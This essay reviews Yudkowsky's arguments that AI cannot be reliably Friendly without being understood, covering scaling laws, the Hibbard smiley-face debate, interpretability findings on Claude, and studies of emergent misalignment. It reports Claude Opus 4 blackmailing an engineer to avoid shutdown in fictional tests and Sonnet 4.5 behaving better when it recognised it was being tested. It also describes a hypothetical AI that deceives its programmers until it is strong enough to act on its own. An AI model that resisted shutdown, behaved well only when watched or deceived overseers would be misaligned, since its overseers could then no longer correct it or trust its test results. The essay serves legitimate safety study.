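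In "Logical or Connectionist AI?", Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who hoped to train a network by random changes was probably underestimating the computing power needed "to do things the truly stupid way". So he accepted that blind variation would produce intelligence given a big enough computer, and he understood that gradient descent needed far less computation. Had he combined these beliefs, he would have had a reason to expect more from large networks than he did. But he lacked evidence that gradient descent would not get stuck. Small networks often seemed to settle on poor solutions, and researchers learned only later that very large ones mostly avoid this.

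Yudkowsky was largely right that a resemblance to neurons was a poor reason for confidence in a design. Transformers owe little to neuroscience. Shane Legg, who expected human-level AI by the mid-2020s, was better than almost anyone on timing. But according to one of Yudkowsky's defenders, about half of Legg's optimism came from discoveries about the brain, and DeepMind has since dropped most of the research they inspired. The training task also mattered, since a transformer trained only on chess would not have learned to write essays. A commenter who had long favoured neural networks argued that language models had turned out rather brain-like, with human-like biases and trouble with arithmetic. Even if so, the likeness came from training, not from engineers copying the brain.

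Whole brain emulation has not produced an AGI. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has around 86 billion, and a wiring diagram alone does not show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with experience. Yudkowsky's concession that emulation would eventually work is therefore still untested. Hanson thought emulation was a likely route to AI, and so far he has been wrong about which route would come first.

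### Were better algorithms the missing insight?

Some of the progress came from new ideas rather than bigger computers, so Yudkowsky might still claim some credit. Researchers kept finding ways to train a model to the same standard with less computing power, while companies used far more computing power on their largest models.

In the 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky objected to estimating the computation needed for AGI by analogy with the brain. His example of such an estimate was 10^16 operations per step for 10^13 steps, or 10^29 operations in total. By outside estimates, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^25 operations, one five-thousandth as many. GPT-4 was not a general intelligence, so the comparison can't show how much computation AGI requires, but it does show how much a network could learn with a tiny fraction of the brain-based figure.

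Better algorithms are a more doubtful example of the insight he wanted. Backpropagation and the transformer are compact ideas, and he admired backpropagation. But they are methods for making a network learn, and he had asked for an account of intelligence that would let a designer tell in advance what a system would do and why. Researchers find many improvements by trying things and keeping what scores well. Each trial uses computing power, so even progress in algorithms depended partly on bigger computers.

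Researchers did find something else that Yudkowsky's argument had left little room for, a reliable forecast without an explanation behind it. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the prediction error of language models fell as the models grew. With enough data and training, they found approximately that

error ∝ N^(−0.076)

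where N is the number of parameters. Doubling the size of a model cuts the error by about 5%, and the pattern held over a very wide range of sizes. By Yudkowsky's own test, a researcher who knew this had some right to be shocked if the next, larger model predicted text no better than the last. The formula gives no hint of which abilities will appear as the error falls, and nobody had it in 2008. The enthusiasts he was arguing with then were betting on neural networks without it.

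## Can an AI that nobody fully understands be made reliably Friendly?

A formula that forecasts how well a larger network will predict text doesn't forecast how the network will treat people. Yudkowsky was worried about this gap in 2008. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* he claimed that nobody could predict a good outcome from an AI built without understanding, not that such an AI was sure to do harm. In *Failure By Affective Analogy* he mocked people who wanted to stamp an AI with Democracy, Love and Apple Pie and paint an American flag on the case, although they couldn't explain how this would affect what the AI did. He wanted designers to be forced to believe that an AI was Friendly because he thought they would otherwise be making the same mistake.

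### Bridges and evolved code

Yudkowsky explains the reasoning behind this standard in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), the book chapter whose "nightmare scenario" his defenders cite. In a 2006 draft, he started from a result in the theory of computing that no general method can work out what an arbitrary program does, or even whether it multiplies two numbers. Engineers still make chips that multiply reliably, because they choose designs they understand. Similarly, a civil engineer can't say how much weight every possible heap of steel would carry, but can design one bridge, calculate that it will hold at least 30 tons, and leave a safety margin.

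This explains how understanding can make a machine reliable, but it doesn't prove that nothing else can. Surgeons relied on general anaesthetics for generations without knowing how they worked, because experience showed that they did. Testing can justify similar trust in software. If a program fails once in every 1,000 cases, its chance of passing 3,000 randomly chosen tests in a row is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. So a tester who sees 3,000 straight passes can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, without knowing how the program works. But the calculation holds only if future cases resemble the tests, and one failure in 1,000 is far too many if a single failure could be a catastrophe.

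Yudkowsky thought the most powerful methods of the time were especially bad for safety. Neural networks were opaque, and that was hard to change. Evolved code usually does what the programmer asked in the circumstances the programmer tested, "but the code may also do something else on the side". Selection removes programs that score badly, so it has no effect on a side behaviour that never changes the score. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalled once persuading a would-be AGI builder that finding the right scoring rule for an evolutionary algorithm would not be enough.

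Yudkowsky also did not think that researchers could add Friendliness to a finished AI. He compared the problem to the Y2K bug. Programmers had not foreseen what their software would need to do decades later, and the bug was very expensive to fix. He feared that AI researchers might have to redo thirty years of work from scratch.

The chapter also treats computing power more carefully than his blog posts do. Yudkowsky wrote that the better the hardware, the less understanding people need to build an AI, with natural selection as the extreme case of enormous computation and no understanding. But he saw no obvious reason why more computing power would help make the AI Friendly. This view describes the later history of deep learning quite well, and it explains his worry better than the slogan that a design won't work unless its maker knows it will.

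He also demanded that an AI's goals survive repeated self-improvement. Suppose that each time an AI rewrites itself, there is a one-in-a-million chance that it corrupts its goals, and that nothing later repairs the damage. If the risks are independent, the chance that the goals survive n rewrites is

(1 − 0.000001)^n

For a million rewrites this is about 37%, and for a billion it is practically zero. Good odds at each step are therefore not enough. But the risk need not build up like this if people can notice and reverse a bad change. Yudkowsky refused to count on that, because he thought an AI might suddenly become much more intelligent and then resist correction. Someone who expects slower progress, with people training and checking each new system, has less reason to insist on a guarantee.

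### Tanks and smiling faces

Yudkowsky told a story about the US Army to show how tests can mislead. Researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network then correctly classified another 50 photographs of each kind. But when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers' tank photographs were from cloudy days and the others were from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

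Yudkowsky could not find a first-hand report of the story and warned that it might be apocryphal, so it is an illustration and not evidence about any real network. The mathematical problem behind it is real. If images have only three pixels, each black or white, there are 2^3 = 8 possible images and 2^8 = 256 ways to sort them into "yes" and "no". After a teacher has labelled five of the images, 2^3 = 8 ways of sorting them still fit every label, and they disagree about the other three images. For black-and-white images 256 pixels wide and high, there are 2^65,536 possible images, so no teacher can label more than a tiny fraction. What the program learns therefore depends on its inductive bias, which is its learning method's preference among the many rules that fit the examples.

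Yudkowsky used this argument against a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Hibbard suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring the result into more intelligent machines as what they value. Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence built this way would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

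Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one primitive kind of neural network. Reinforcement learning is a general framework in which a system learns to act in ways that bring it reward, and many algorithms fit it. Hibbard also thought the scenario contradicted itself, because it required an AI intelligent enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one.

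Yudkowsky's answer to the charge of contradiction, in an email headed *Two draft papers* (Yudkowsky, 2006), was that the AI does not inspect its code and reject it if it is wrong, because the AI is the code. He later added that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as someone wants. Any computer can detect that two photographs differ, but nothing in a photograph marks it as a good example of a smile. Even a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake if given the same tank photographs.

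In his last reply, Hibbard (2006) pointed out that people mostly agree on what counts as human, and argued that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify things as they do. In 2004 he had replaced his fixed recogniser with one that would keep learning from people's agreement. Yudkowsky expected the new one to fail in a similar way, with an AI making tiny speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard did not think anyone could prove that an AI would stay friendly for ever, and wrote that "more likely" was "about as good as it gets".

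Later developments in AI have supported Hibbard's position on the learning of concepts. Language models can explain why a molecular smiley face is not a happy person, although nobody wrote a definition of happiness for them. They learned from vast amounts of human writing, which narrows down the possibilities much more than 100 photographs do. But Yudkowsky also argued in *Magical Categories*, a post from August 2008, that even if Hibbard had conveyed exactly what he meant by a smile, a powerful AI that valued smiles could still wire people's faces into permanent ones. The AI might know that its makers would be horrified, but this would not change its goal.

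This distinction between knowing and caring still divides the two sides. Some people now think a learned approximation of what humans want could be good enough for an AI to aim at. Others answer that a model's knowledge of human values doesn't ensure that its training has made it act on them. One commenter on *Magical Categories* pointed out that this also makes testing harder. A weak AI that wanted smiles would gain little from the few it could get by pleasing its programmers. Its main reason to behave well would be to trick them until it was strong enough to get smiles in other ways.

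Hibbard later moved closer to Yudkowsky's position. In 2012 he wrote a piece on the error in his 2001 column, and that December he became a research associate at Yudkowsky's institute, according to *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, the web page where he lists his writings.

Ben Goertzel, another AGI researcher, complained in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* that he had not seen "a clear logical argument" that an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly design would probably lead to disaster, and that he had to piece one together himself. The tank story gives a reason not to trust a system on the basis of its tests, but that is far from showing that the system will probably kill everyone.

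### Copying a person

A copied brain is a difficult case for the claim that reliability requires understanding. In the 2008 dialogue, the man proposed duplicating a brain neuron by neuron. Yudkowsky replied that building a flying machine requires a concept of lift, which addressed whether the plan would work but not whether the result would be safe.

If technicians made a faithful copy of a woman whose friends had found her honest and kind for forty years, her friends could predict much of what the copy would do, even if nobody knew how her neurons produced her honesty. They would need good evidence that the copy was accurate, but not a theory of how minds work. Yudkowsky had accepted this kind of inference for processes that are nearly identical inside. An evolved program has no original whose past behavior people can check. Hanson therefore had a point when he wrote, in his closing post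 of the 2008 debate, that modelling AI on brain copies "would allow more reliable value matches".

The prediction gets weaker as the copy's circumstances become less like the original's. No one has ever had to cope with running a thousand times faster than their friends or with having a million duplicates. Making the copy more intelligent would be riskier still. Yudkowsky argued in his chapter that evolution had not built the brain to be modified, and that even a change in its chemical balance can trigger schizophrenia. Upgrading people without making them insane, he argued, would require a detailed understanding of how the brain works. When a reader of *Magical Categories* asked why an AI couldn't be exactly like Hibbard, another replied that the world already had a Hibbard and that the aim was something far more intelligent that kept his values. The second reader added that a Hibbard who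 could modify himself would most likely go insane.

Language models also imitate people, but much less completely. A program that perfectly imitated a decent person would be as safe as that person. Developers first train language models to predict human writing, which rewards similar text whether or not a similar mechanism produces it. The text comes from millions of people, including liars and novelists writing dialogue for murderers. Further training rewards the model for completing tasks, which can lead it to act in ways no person would. Its resemblance to people is some evidence about how it will behave, but much weaker than a faithful brain copy would give.

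### Grown, not crafted

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the safety argument in terms of deep learning in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that companies grow AIs rather than craft them. Engineers understand the process that adjusts a network's billions of numbers, but they can't tell from those numbers what the AI wants, much as a biologist can't tell from a baby's DNA what sort of person she will become. They also argue that training does not reliably produce the goals that trainers intend. For example, natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories.

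They do not think the ignorance has to be permanent. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the book's online supplement, calls intelligence "intelligible in principle", though not easy to understand. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agrees with them about the present state of knowledge. *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, an essay on interpretability research, quotes him writing in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work".

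Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, had already attacked the comparison with evolution in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. He argued that people like ice cream because they ate it and their brains rewarded them for it. Natural selection could not intervene when this happened, but an AI developer controls the rewards. His lesson was "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". A reader asked what would happen if someone rewarded bad actions on purpose. Even well-meaning developers have to recognise a bad action before they can avoid rewarding it, and this gets harder when they can't easily check the AI's work.

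Pope and Nora Belrose went further in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, which put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. They argued that people can control an AI more precisely than they can control each other. Parents and employers can only reward or punish what they see, whereas developers can read every number in a network, and gradient descent adjusts all of them directly. Developers can also run the same model through thousands of tests and reset it each time. They expected models to learn human values early in training, before becoming capable of elaborate deception, because moral judgements are common in human writing and fairly simple to learn.

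Their point about access is true, but being able to read and change a network's numbers doesn't mean understanding them. The researchers in the tank story could have done both, and gradient descent would still have stopped adjusting their network once it sorted the photographs correctly, because that was the only measure of success they had given it. The argument about values is stronger. If models acquire decent values before they can deceive anyone, developers may not need to understand every part of them. Experiments can help settle whether this happens.

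Another 2023 essay, *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* by a LessWrong writer called 1a3orn, took its title from Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody can understand the huge tables of numbers inside these models. 1a3orn argued that these tables might be the best option available. Any system that can do what a language model does has to store an enormous amount of detail. A network stores it in a uniform way and uses a few simple operations throughout, so a method for studying one part often works on others. A brain, or a program that many people had patched for decades, might be harder to study. This seriously challenges the plan to find a theory first, because nobody has produced an equally capable system that is easier to understand. But even the best available option may not be safe enough.

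### What researchers can see inside

In 2025 Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, took to reach its answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they replaced parts of the model with a substitute whose units more often match ideas people recognise, such as "Texas". They then worked out which units influenced which others, and checked the results by changing units in the original model. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, activity for "Dallas" led to activity for "Texas", and then to "Austin". When they replaced the "Texas" activity with activity for "California", the model answered "Sacramento".

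Their study of addition has a parallel in Yudkowsky's parable about engineers who build adding machines without knowing the rule for addition. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the answer's approximate size and another to determine that its last digit was 5, then combined them to get 95. Nobody had designed this method. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Asking a model to explain itself is therefore not a reliable way to find out what it does.

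The tracing method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what was happening in the model. This is good evidence that networks are not hopelessly mysterious, but partly explaining a quarter of a model's answers is not enough to compel anyone to believe that it is Friendly.

Partial knowledge of a model can still be useful. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team had moved towards safety tasks where it could measure its progress with current models. One of the cases that influenced him came from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested. Anthropic's researchers found and suppressed patterns of internal activity connected with this, and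 bad behaviour became somewhat more common. They learned that the model's good test results depended partly on its recognising the tests, even though they lacked a complete account of how it worked.

### Does good behaviour carry over?

Experiments have found that a little further training on one narrow kind of bad example, such as harmful medical advice, can make a well-behaved model give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, describe the damage as broad but uneven. They tried different training schedules to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well with less harm elsewhere, and found no strong example of this.

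That supports Yudkowsky's worry that training can have unintended effects. But Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's internal activity on test questions, measured before the narrow training, could help predict how well it would behave on those questions afterwards. So an unexplained effect can be partly predictable, which Yudkowsky's argument gave little reason to expect.

Good behaviour can spread as well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) discusses a test in which Anthropic placed models in fictional dilemmas, including one where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4, had chosen blackmail in up to 96% of trials. According to a summary, Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training a model on examples of good responses cut its blackmail rate from 22% to 15%. When the responses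 also included reasoning about the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to 3%.

The researchers then tried examples much less like the test, with a user facing an ethical dilemma and the AI giving advice. About 3 million tokens of this material (a token is a word or part of a word) worked as well as 85 million tokens that imitated the test. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's post about the research, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the test.

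These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can improve an AI's conduct without first understanding how it works. The researchers' training changed behaviour in a situation quite unlike the training examples, whereas the tank network failed to generalise in this way. But they found the best training method by experiment and measured its success with tests. Sonnet 4.5 behaved better partly because it recognised tests, so we can't tell from a perfect score on a well-known test how a model will act when the stakes are real.

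In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some training does carry over to very different situations, as the experiments with ethical advice showed. But developers still can't reliably predict which training will carry over, and they would need to do so before relying on a model in untested situations.
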